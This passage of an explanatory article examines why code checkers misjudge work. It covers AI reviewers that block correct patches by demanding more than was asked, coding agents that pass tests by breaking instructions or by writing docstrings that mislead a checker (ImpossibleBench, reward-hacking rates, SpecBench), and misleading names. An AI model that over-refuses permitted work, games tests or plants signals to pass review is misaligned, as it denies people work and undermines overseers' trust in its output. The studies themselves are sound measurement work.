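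The nine combinations of model and effort produced 27 false blocks, which differ from the older models' mistakes. Only one of the 27 described a defect that did not occur, and two more could not be verified. In 18 cases the defect was real, but the fix that Django's maintainers had accepted had it too. In 15 rejections, the reviewer required more than the issue specified. These reviewers mostly understood what the code did but misjudged how much the team wanted from it.

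That conclusion is tentative because Claude models sorted the 27 cases and no person checked their work, the 35 correct patches are too few for precise rates, and two of the three researchers belong to a project that uses AI review to decide which changes to accept. Shen and colleagues also found that stronger tests reject 16.7% of all the AI-written Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests. This is a useful second base rate alongside the 5% assumed above. The next table applies both rates to the reviewers discussed so far. Its counts again use the 5% rate, with 50 faulty submissions out of 1,000.

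| Reviewer and material | Correct work blocked | Faulty work blocked | Faulty work passed | Blocks that are wrong | The same if 16.7% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Python exercises | 249 | 49 | 1 | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, hardware modules | 275 | 48 | 2 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, hardware modules | 17 | 48 | 2 | 26% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort, Django patches | 109 | 25 | 25 | 82% | 54% |
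| Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, Django patches | 54 | 26 | 24 | 67% | 35% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 appears twice, with very different results. The Django patches were a harder test because the wrong ones had already passed one set of tests. Most of the hardware tasks also came from a public benchmark that the model may have seen in training. The hardware figure is uncertain too, because it rests on two false blocks in 114 modules. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, which would make more than half of the blocks wrong at a 5% base rate. A team therefore can't assume a false-block rate from someone else's benchmark will hold for its own code.

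### Reasoning first, and running the fix

Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o reject more correct code, but whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict seems to matter. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first. Mahmud instead told the models to trace the circuit step by step before they decided. The rate of false blocks fell from 58.8% to 19.3% for GPT-4.1 and from 38.6% to 15.8% for Gemma 4 31B. It changed little for the strongest models, which already reasoned at length before answering.

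Mahmud tested the two changes separately on three models that had benefited. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling the models to trace the circuit after giving a verdict did not help. In 15 of the original answers, a model had given a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. All 15 were correct when the reasoning came first. But GPT-4.1's false passes also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%, so part of the gain came from greater leniency.

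Asking the same model several times doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat the same misreading of the requirement. When Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models, all five answers agreed on more than nine-tenths of the modules, so accuracy stayed level or fell slightly.

Jin and Chen test a remedy that relies on running code. If the reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

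- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to a pass.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the reviewer has broken working code, and the filter again passes the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the block stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be wrong. The filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the reviewer judge again, up to twice. If that doesn't settle the matter, the block stands.

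Averaged over the five models, false blocks fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval they fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while false passes rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. (The starting figure of 46.0% is ten points higher than the one the same model and prompt gave in the main experiment, which shows how much such rates can vary.)

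These gains overstate what a checker could achieve without a specification. The benchmark's tests include the right answers, and a team with such tests could run them and would have little need for a reviewer's opinion. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, false passes rose by 2.5 points for several models.

Comparing the original with the reviewer's fix is useful even when nobody knows the right outputs. If the two behave the same on every input tried, the objection has no visible consequence and the checker can drop it. If they differ, the checker can show someone an input where they do.

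### A sound rule applied to an exception

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a case in which running the tests exposed the mistake. The security firm publishes Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied from one repository into another. The tool crashed for a developer, who asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a central recursive function (one that calls itself), described the bug in detail, and submitted a long pull request that replaced the recursion with a loop.

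Given the kind of data it received, this function could only call itself a few times. Recursion is a reasonable worry in Python, because a function that calls itself too many times crashes the program, and the engineer, who hadn't looked at his function for months, at first found Claude's explanation plausible. When he tried the new version, it no longer crashed, but it produced no output and failed the unit tests.

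Two file names in the developer's repository caused the crash, not the recursion. The names differed only in capitalisation, and macOS normally treats such names as the same. Git, the version-control program that Vendetect calls, reported an error, and Vendetect passed it on with a technical trace that made it look like a fault in Vendetect.

Claude was repairing code, but a reviewer that reasoned the same way would have blocked a working function from being merged. The wrong diagnosis looked right because the crash disappeared. A code comment about the limit on the recursion might have prevented the mistake, though Trail of Bits can't tell whether Claude missed the limit or didn't trust it.

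Studies of developers' replies to AI reviewers suggest that this happens regularly. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers' most common reason for not adopting an AI reviewer's comment was that the code reflected an intentional design decision. Core developers, who know the project best, gave 81 of these 112 replies. Replies that called a suggestion incorrect came about equally from core and occasional contributors. It seems that occasional contributors can spot factual mistakes, but that it often takes a long-standing member of the team to recognise that something odd is deliberate. If so, an occasional contributor may change such code because a reviewer asked for it.

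*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, although the share declined over time. This isn't a false-block rate, because it includes correct comments that the developer didn't care to act on, and because a comment doesn't stop a merge. One of the study's categories is suggestions to improve code that the developer had knowingly left suboptimal.

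In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers named missing implicit project knowledge as a source of incorrect AI feedback, and 28% named missing code or documentation from outside the pull request. Some teams respond by giving the AI reviewer access to that material, or by adding what people say in review sessions to its instructions.

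### Tests that demand unstated details

A test can block correct work just as a reviewer can, and it looks more objective. Whoever writes a test usually has a particular implementation in mind, and any detail of it that the test checks becomes a requirement. A person who does the task without seeing the test can meet that requirement only by luck.

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard this is to avoid. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives the text of a GitHub issue, and hidden tests from the pull request that originally resolved the issue then check the model's code. Three software engineers reviewed every task for fairness before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64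 attempts.

The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the flawed tasks found here already make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

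One task is to make Pylint, a Python linter, use type hints when it draws diagrams of a program. The hidden tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A solution that draws the right diagrams but gives its helper a different name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another task, the issue describes one missing answer from `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the reported issue fails.

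A model can sometimes pass such a test by remembering the answer. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only` that its description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. It passed because it knew Django's history, which an equally competent newcomer wouldn't know.

Shen and colleagues had the same problem with the stronger tests they used to label their Django patches. When they rechecked the labels, they moved seven patches from wrong to correct because the failing test checked details such as a helper's name or the wording of a message. For 32 of the 55 patches they still counted as wrong, a Claude model judged that the issue did not require the behaviour being tested. Reviewers may therefore have been right to accept some of the work that the study counts as faulty.

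OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some are broken because their tests are too strict or enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others because their tests are too weak.

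The auditors had to decide which unstated requirements were unfair, since a competent programmer can work out many of them. The AI agents that investigated the tasks had access to each project's repository so that they could tell which gaps nearby code and the project's conventions would fill. The AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and the human engineers counted 249. So people and models did not fully agree on what a task had asked for, even with the description, the tests and a reference solution available.

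## How a wrong inference passes faulty work

A checker can pass faulty code in two ways. It may fail to detect that one of its rules applies and report nothing, which looks the same as a clean check. Or it may examine the code and approve it because a plausible name makes the code look right.

Suppose a team requires every day-count function to state its convention, and its linter finds these functions by looking for `day_count` in their names. The linter would skip `month_fraction`, which divides by 30. Now suppose someone renames the function `calendar_month_fraction` but leaves the division unchanged. An AI reviewer that relies on the name may approve it for the landlord's rents and explain that it returns the fraction of a calendar month. A reader could find the reviewer's mistake in that explanation, but could find the linter's only by noticing that its output doesn't mention the function.

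### A test that never runs

The Python testing tool pytest finds tests by name. According to its *Good Integration Practices*, it looks by default for files that match `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`, where the asterisk stands for any text. It then collects functions whose names begin with `test` from those files, including functions inside classes whose names begin with `Test`.

Imagine that the landlord's project has these files:

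```text
tests/
    test_bonds.py      2 tests
    test_rent.py       3 tests
    month_tests.py     1 test
```

The last file contains the test that matters most:

```python
def test_february_is_a_whole_month():
    assert month_fraction(28) == 1
```

The function returns 0.933 for 28 days, so this test ought to fail. But `month_tests.py` has an extra "s" and matches neither pattern. pytest never opens the file, and its report looks roughly like this:

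```text
collected 5 items

tests/test_bonds.py ..        [ 40%]
tests/test_rent.py ...        [100%]

5 passed
```

Everything in the report is true. If someone renames the file to `month_test.py`, the next report begins with "collected 6 items" and ends with "1 failed, 5 passed".

The loss shows up when the number of items pytest collected is compared with a text search of the folder, because pytest collects five and the search finds six functions that begin with `test`. Comparing the count with the previous run is less reliable. It works when someone misnames a file that pytest used to collect, since the count drops from six to five. If the misnamed file is new, the count stays at five, so a reviewer has to check that it rose by the number of tests the change adds.

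Smaller slips have the same effect. pytest ignores a function called `february_test` even in a correctly named file, because it recognizes the `_test` ending only in file names. Projects can also change the patterns, and pytest's *Changing standard (Python) test discovery* shows how to make it look for "check" instead of "test". A newcomer to such a project who follows the usual convention may write tests that never run.

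Some tools look for the problem directly. coatless-py-pkg's *TS004* rule flags files in the test folder that match neither default pattern, because pytest may skip them silently. It looks only at file names, so it would miss `february_test`. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, recommend keeping the identifier and result of every test the tool collected. A list is safer than a total, which stays the same if one test is lost and another is added.

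The program that reads the test results can also misread them. Wu and colleagues describe an audit, UTBoost, that corrected how SWE-bench's software reads its test logs. That correction alone changed the recorded outcome for 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified also leaves out some tests by design, judging a patch only on the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the other available test files on 877 patches by three AI tools that had passed this check. Excluding failures that concerned only coding conventions, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' own fix passed.

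One of the 68 had to make Django encode session data in an older format. It passed the tests the benchmark ran but failed an existing Django test that the benchmark didn't run. That test checks the function that decodes the older format, and it apparently failed because the new encoding was incompatible with the old decoder.

Running every existing test misses behaviour that no test covers. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which compares a patch with the developers' fix. It first finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. A language model then reads both versions and writes tests meant to pass on one and fail on the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version and keeps only those that pass every time on one and fail at least once on the other.

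PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of these, 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

One difference was in SymPy, the mathematics library. With automatic evaluation off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The fault lay in the use of `im(a)`, which gives the imaginary part of a coordinate. With evaluation off, it returned something that Python treats as true for every coordinate. Slightly shortened, an AI tool's patch read:

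```python
if evaluate:
    if any(im(a) for a in coords):
        raise ValueError(...)
```

The developers' version, shortened in the same way, was:

```python
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The AI tool's patch stops the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation is off, so it also accepts coordinates that are actually imaginary. The benchmark's tests included no such coordinates. PatchDiff's test included one, and only the developers' version rejected it.

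Different behaviour may still be correct, because an issue rarely specifies what should happen for every input. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 had broken something that used to work, as the SymPy patch did, and 6 had fixed only part of the problem. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, if the sample is typical. The true figure would be higher if some of the undecided patches were wrong too.

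In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference arose because the AI tool changed something the developers left alone. Only 4 of the differences arose because the tool left out a change the developers made. A reviewer who checks only the requested changes would therefore miss many of these differences.

### Stronger tests and human maintainers

The tools in that study are now old, but later work has found the same problem. Wu and colleagues report that SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the benchmark's tests, rejected 19.8% of submissions that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). Shen, Zhang and Wang found a similar rate, 16.7%, for Django patches.

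Some of the rejected submissions may be valid. SWE-ABS reports that an inspection of its new tests found some, across 53 of the 500 tasks, that depended on details of the developers' own patch. The researchers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but similar ones may remain.

Human reviewers set a stricter standard. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. Roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. (They accepted only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged.)

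This figure doesn't mean that half of the patches failed to work, because the maintainers gave poor code quality as one reason, alongside failure to fix the issue and damage to other code. A badly written but working patch counts as a false pass only if the intended specification includes the project's standards. The AI tools also had only one attempt, while a human contributor could revise a patch after a review. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

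AI-written tests can have similar gaps, because a patch will pass a test written from the same misreading of the issue. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI-written tests checked patches for reported issues. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the model used the AI-written tests to revise its patches, 251 passed, but 64 of those (25.5%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the share failing the hidden tests rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

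A large number of passing tests doesn't show that the work is correct. The code-first agent that Shukla and colleagues studied wrote 1,384 tests, and about 1,200 of them passed, yet it missed many bugs that the request-first agent found with only 566 tests.

### Names that point the wrong way

Names can lead a checker to the wrong conclusion even when it examines the code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied Django patches, measured this with Face/Off, a method that renames functions, parameters and variables defined within a piece of code without changing the program's behaviour. One version uses neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and another uses misleading names taken from an unrelated piece of code.

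The researchers showed each model the code and two descriptions, one of that code and one of the code its misleading names came from. The model had to choose the right description, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
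| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |

Both kinds of renaming remove the information in the original names. GPT-4o mini did as well with placeholders as with the original names, so it could make the choice without that information. Its score fell, by almost 23 points, only when the new names pointed to the other description, so the loss came from misdirection rather than missing information. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 11 points with placeholders and another 29 with misleading names, so both problems affected it.

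This test was deliberately hard, because the wrong description matched the misleading names. It can't show how often names in ordinary projects mislead a model.

In a second task, closer to a checker's work, the model saw one description and had to say whether it matched the code. If we treat the description as the requirement, accepting a wrong description is a false pass and rejecting a correct one is a false block. The table gives each rate first with the original names, then with the misleading ones.

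| Model | Wrong descriptions accepted | Correct descriptions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% / 3.4% | 23.5% / 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0% / 1.2% | 19.0% / 52.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% / 18.1% | 12.1% / 40.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% / 0.7% | 43.5% / 85.0% |

Llama 3 70B accepted about 18% of wrong descriptions when names were misleading, but none with the original names or placeholders. The other three models accepted few. In this task, misleading names mainly caused false blocks, as all four models rejected far more correct descriptions.

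Names also affected the code that models wrote. In one example, a function calculated how far numbers lie from their average. The researchers renamed it `even_odd_count` and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the beginning:

```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line still calculates an average, but the model then wrote code to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference. With the original names or placeholders, it completed the function correctly. In a separate test, the researchers changed one name at a time. Changing the function's name harmed the models' summaries most, although that name appeared only about once in each piece of code and parameters appeared about three times.

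Names can cause false passes even when they imply nothing about what a program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether programs solved a given task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 19.3% of the wrong Python programs, and 31.0% when the researchers replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters. It also accepted more of the correct programs, so it was more lenient in general. Moon and colleagues suggest that models may take unusual names as a sign of sophistication. When a comment simply called the code correct, the model accepted 34.7% of the wrong programs.

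### When the nearby code gives the answer

Misleading names did little harm when the surrounding code showed a variable's type. Shen, Xi and colleagues chose 317 variables, from 217 projects, whose types a reader could work out from nearby code. For example, a variable that starts as an empty list and then receives items is a list, whatever its name. They renamed only the chosen variable each time and asked three models for its type.

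| Model | Original name | Placeholder | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

None of the differences from the original names was statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better with misleading names. The task was easy, since most of the variables had simple types and the other names in the code stayed as they were. But the result suggests that a checker should ask narrow questions that can be answered from the code. "Does this function divide by 30?" is a safer question for a model than "Does this function return the fraction of a calendar month?", because the second depends on a purpose that the division doesn't reveal.

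### What prompting and training repaired

Shen, Xi and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt for models summarising code. They added examples of renamed code with correct answers, and told the model that the names might be altered and that it should replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores for code with misleading names improved, but no prompt fully closed the gap with the scores for the original code, which hardly changed.

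The result was similar for three smaller models after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The researchers fine-tuned them on code with placeholders and scored their summaries by how much wording overlapped with human-written summaries.

| Model | Original names, before / after | Misleading names, before / after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 19.50 / 18.49 | 9.84 / 13.83 | 41% |
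| CodeT5 | 22.64 / 20.85 | 11.69 / 14.95 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 22.22 / 20.73 | 12.31 / 15.95 | 37% |

The training recovered 30% to 41% of the performance lost to misleading names, but made results on normal code slightly worse. When half of the training examples kept their original names, both the recovery and the loss on normal code were smaller.

Hiding all names from a checker would also cause errors. In the matching task, placeholders raised the share of correct descriptions that GPT-4o mini rejected from 23.5% to 40.6%. It seems better to use placeholders for a second check. If a model approves a function under its original name but rejects it under a neutral one, someone should look at the code, since the approval may have depended on the name.

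### Newer models

Shen and Xi's team prompted models from 2023 and 2024. Studies published in 2026 have tested newer models, but mostly on other tasks, such as predicting a program's output. A model can predict the output correctly and still misjudge whether it is what the developers wanted.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, replaced the names in short Python functions with common names picked at random from 50 popular projects, so most of the new names were out of place but not designed to mislead. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 98.37%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24% to 75.75%.

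Names are probably not the main cause of the second result. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell about as much when Spiess and colleagues kept the names and rearranged the code, and it fell to 79.61% when they changed only the inputs. The model may have been relying on familiarity with the benchmark. Gemini's result shows that a strong model can follow a short program almost perfectly even when its names are unsuitable.

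*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares the effects of uninformative and misleading names, and its results support the misdirection account. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model from 2025, predicted outputs correctly 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B showed the same pattern, with 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. The 50 computer science students who did the same tasks in an earlier study were less affected, at 40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%. The comparison covers only 20 short functions, and several weaker models scored too low on all versions to show much of an effect.

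Larger models may correct misleading names in some settings and repeat them in others. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected wrong names in readable code. When it reconstructed deliberately obfuscated code, it kept the wrong names, often beside comments that correctly described the operation. Asking it to check the names against the calculation didn't help. The study covers two programs, and the readable-code result rests on a few single runs.

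Real projects contain many cues besides names. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested AI agents on SWE-bench Verified after changing the repositories' appearance at four levels. The share of issues resolved fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. These figures combine all four kinds of change, so they can't isolate the effect of names, but they show that newer models still do better when a repository looks familiar.

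## When the author of the work controls the signals

Researchers planted the misleading names in the renaming experiments, but in an ordinary project the code's author chooses the names, writes the comments and decides what to import. That author is now often an AI agent whose work has to pass a checker. The agent benefits from any convention the checker relies on, even without trying to.

Suppose the checker in a bond-pricing project looks less closely at functions whose docstrings name a day-count convention. An agent adds `month_fraction` with the docstring "Fraction of a month under 30/360", but the code that calls it counts actual calendar days. The mismatch may be an accident, if the agent copied the phrase from a neighbouring file. It may be a habit from training, if training rewarded approved code and reviewers approved documented code more often. Or the agent may have realised the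 statement was false and written it anyway to get the code accepted. In all three cases, the checker reads the same docstring and wrongly passes the function.

### Why some signals are hard to imitate

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers a similar problem in hiring, where an employer can't see how productive applicants are and has to judge them by things like education. Spence calls attributes that applicants can change "signals" and those they can't, such as age, "indices". For a coding agent, a docstring is a signal in this sense, and the user's original request is an index.

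Education distinguishes applicants only if it costs productive people less than unproductive ones. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. An amount *y* of education, in money and effort, costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The choices are then:

less productive workers stay away if 2 − y\* < 1, so y\* > 1

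more productive workers get the education if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, so y\* < 2

For any *y*\* between 1 and 2, only the productive workers get the education, so the employer's belief about it is right. But if education cost both groups *y*/2, everyone would get it at any *y*\* in that range, and the employer could no longer use it to distinguish between them.

Once authors respond to a check, a signal stays informative only while it takes more effort to produce for faulty work than for good work. Type declarations partly meet this condition when a compiler enforces them, because an author has to fix mismatched types before the code will compile. Docstrings don't, since an agent can describe a wrong function as fluently as a right one. Asking for longer docstrings wouldn't help. In Spence's example, raising the education threshold *y*\* from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information, but it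 raises the productive workers' costs from 0.55 to 0.95.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the same problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant can then change a case's features, at a cost, before Jury applies the rule. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes a case whenever doing so costs less than 2 and turns a rejection into an acceptance. Jury wants the verdicts to be correct for the original cases.

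Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits children according to the number of books at home, which is strongly correlated with success at school. Parents who know the criterion can fill an attic with unread books. The researchers call such behaviour "gaming" and stress that it need not be dishonest or against the rules.

Sometimes Jury can correct for gaming by setting a higher threshold. Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books do well, and that each extra book costs 0.02. A family will then buy up to 99 books if that gets it admitted, so a threshold of 200 admits exactly the families that started with more than 100. Jury's verdicts are correct again, although many of these families have bought books they won't read. If books were free, no threshold would work, because every family could reach it. Docstrings are close to this case, because an AI agent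 can add them with almost no effort.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal rules for costs like those in the book example, but proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard for costs in general. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily change many features of a message, but a message meant to spread a harmful link has to include the link. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were inaccurate. In code, the closest equivalent is a feature that the program needs in order to work.

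Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. An agent that can revise and resubmit a rejected change sees another decision with each submission.

### When faulty work carries the signal too

Suppose that 90% of the functions submitted to the bond project are good, and that a docstring naming the convention appears on 95% of the good functions and 30% of the faulty ones. The probability that a function with such a docstring is good is

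(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.855 / 0.885 ≈ 96.6%

If agents then start putting the docstring on 95% of faulty functions as well, the probability becomes

0.855 / (0.855 + 0.095) = 90%

This is the share of functions the checker would have assumed were good without reading any docstrings. The docstring used to multiply the 9 to 1 odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and now it multiplies them by 1.

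The damage is greater if the docstring exempts a function from a deeper check. The exempted share of faulty work then rises from 30% to 95%. For 1,000 functions, 100 of them faulty, the numbers are:

| Faulty functions with the docstring | Confidence when it is present | Faulty functions exempted | Functions sent to the deeper check | Faulty functions among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.6% | 30 | 115 | 70 |
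| 60% | 93.4% | 60 | 85 | 40 |
| 95% | 90.0% | 95 | 50 | 5 |

A team that watched only the deeper check would think the code was improving, because the share of faulty functions among those checked falls from 61% to 10%. Meanwhile, the number of faulty functions that escape the check more than triples. In Spence's model, the employer eventually sees how productive each new worker is and can adjust wages for the next applicants. Exempted functions give the checker no such feedback unless someone later reports a bug.

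None of this requires bad intent. If careless programmers tend to skip documentation, a docstring is evidence of care, but not when an agent documents everything it writes. Spence makes a similar point about education, which people may pursue for the wage without thinking of it as a signal.

The rates in this example are invented. A team can estimate its own by taking changes that were later found to be faulty and counting how many carried the signal. Agents and people need separate counts, because a docstring that is still useful evidence about a colleague's work may not be for an agent's.

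### How one agent can change common practice

An agent can also weaken a convention by writing a lot of code that ignores it. The day-count rule that 40 of 41 files follow scores z = 1.6, with p₀ = 0.9. Suppose that an agent adds 20 files that calculate interest without calling the shared function:

z = (40/61 − 0.9) / √(0.09/61) = −0.244 / 0.0384 ≈ −6.4

The rule now ranks so low that a person who reads from the top will probably never reach the original exception or the 20 new ones. Four new files would have been enough to push the score below zero. The agent may simply have solved each task from general knowledge without looking for the project's own function. The next agent that reads the neighbouring files for guidance will find 21 examples that don't use that function.

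All 20 files came from one agent, so they could count as a single decision, which gives 40 of 42 and a score of 1.1. The same correction should then apply to the 40 older files, since one person may have copied those too. A simpler approach is to calculate the score from the project as it was before the agent's changes, and to have a person confirm that the convention has changed before the checker drops it.

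### Passing the tests against the instructions

Tests are the signal coding agents most often work towards. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests by violating the stated task. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming exercises, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same case.

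The researchers instructed the agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the description. Correct code fails these tests, so every pass is a violation. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that the original developers' fix and the unchanged code both failed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally passed more often, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

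A test is also evidence of what the user wants, so an agent could reasonably wonder whether the description or the test was mistaken. That doubt might excuse some of the one-off passes if the instructions hadn't covered the situation, but not the conflicting ones, because no sensible function satisfies both demands.

The passing rates depended heavily on the conditions. All the figures in this table are for conflicting tests.

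| Change in conditions | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
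| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The loosest instructions asked the agent to pass all the tests as well as follow the description, so in some of those passes it was doing what it was told. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed that request. The stricter wording had no significant effect on scores for the original LiveCodeBench exercises, so using it as a precaution has little downside. The option to stop reduced such passes much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models.

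Hiding the tests from the agents cut the violation rate to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their legitimate performance, though some violations remained.

Newer models still do this. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged such solutions. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

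Rates on impossible tasks are weak evidence about ordinary work, where an agent usually has an honest way to succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, covers a broader range of tasks. Anthropic used another model to search coding episodes from training for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. Mythos 5.1 made such an attempt and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts overall were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model compared on shared tasks. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

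The rates of 0.06% and 76% don't contradict each other. The 0.06% is the share of all sampled training episodes in which a violation was rewarded, while the 76% is the pass rate on tasks where every pass is a violation. A real project probably falls somewhere in between, since some of its tests will be wrong, as some were in the public benchmarks OpenAI audited.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem without impossible tasks. The agent works from a written specification and can use tests that cover each feature separately. Hidden tests then check how the features work together, as the same specification requires. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

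Δ = (pass rate on the visible tests) − (pass rate on the hidden tests)

*SpecBench* calls this the "reward hacking gap", after the usual term for scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. But an honest agent of limited ability could also show a gap, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Whatever its cause, the gap is useful to a checker because it shows how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work.

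### Accident, training or deception

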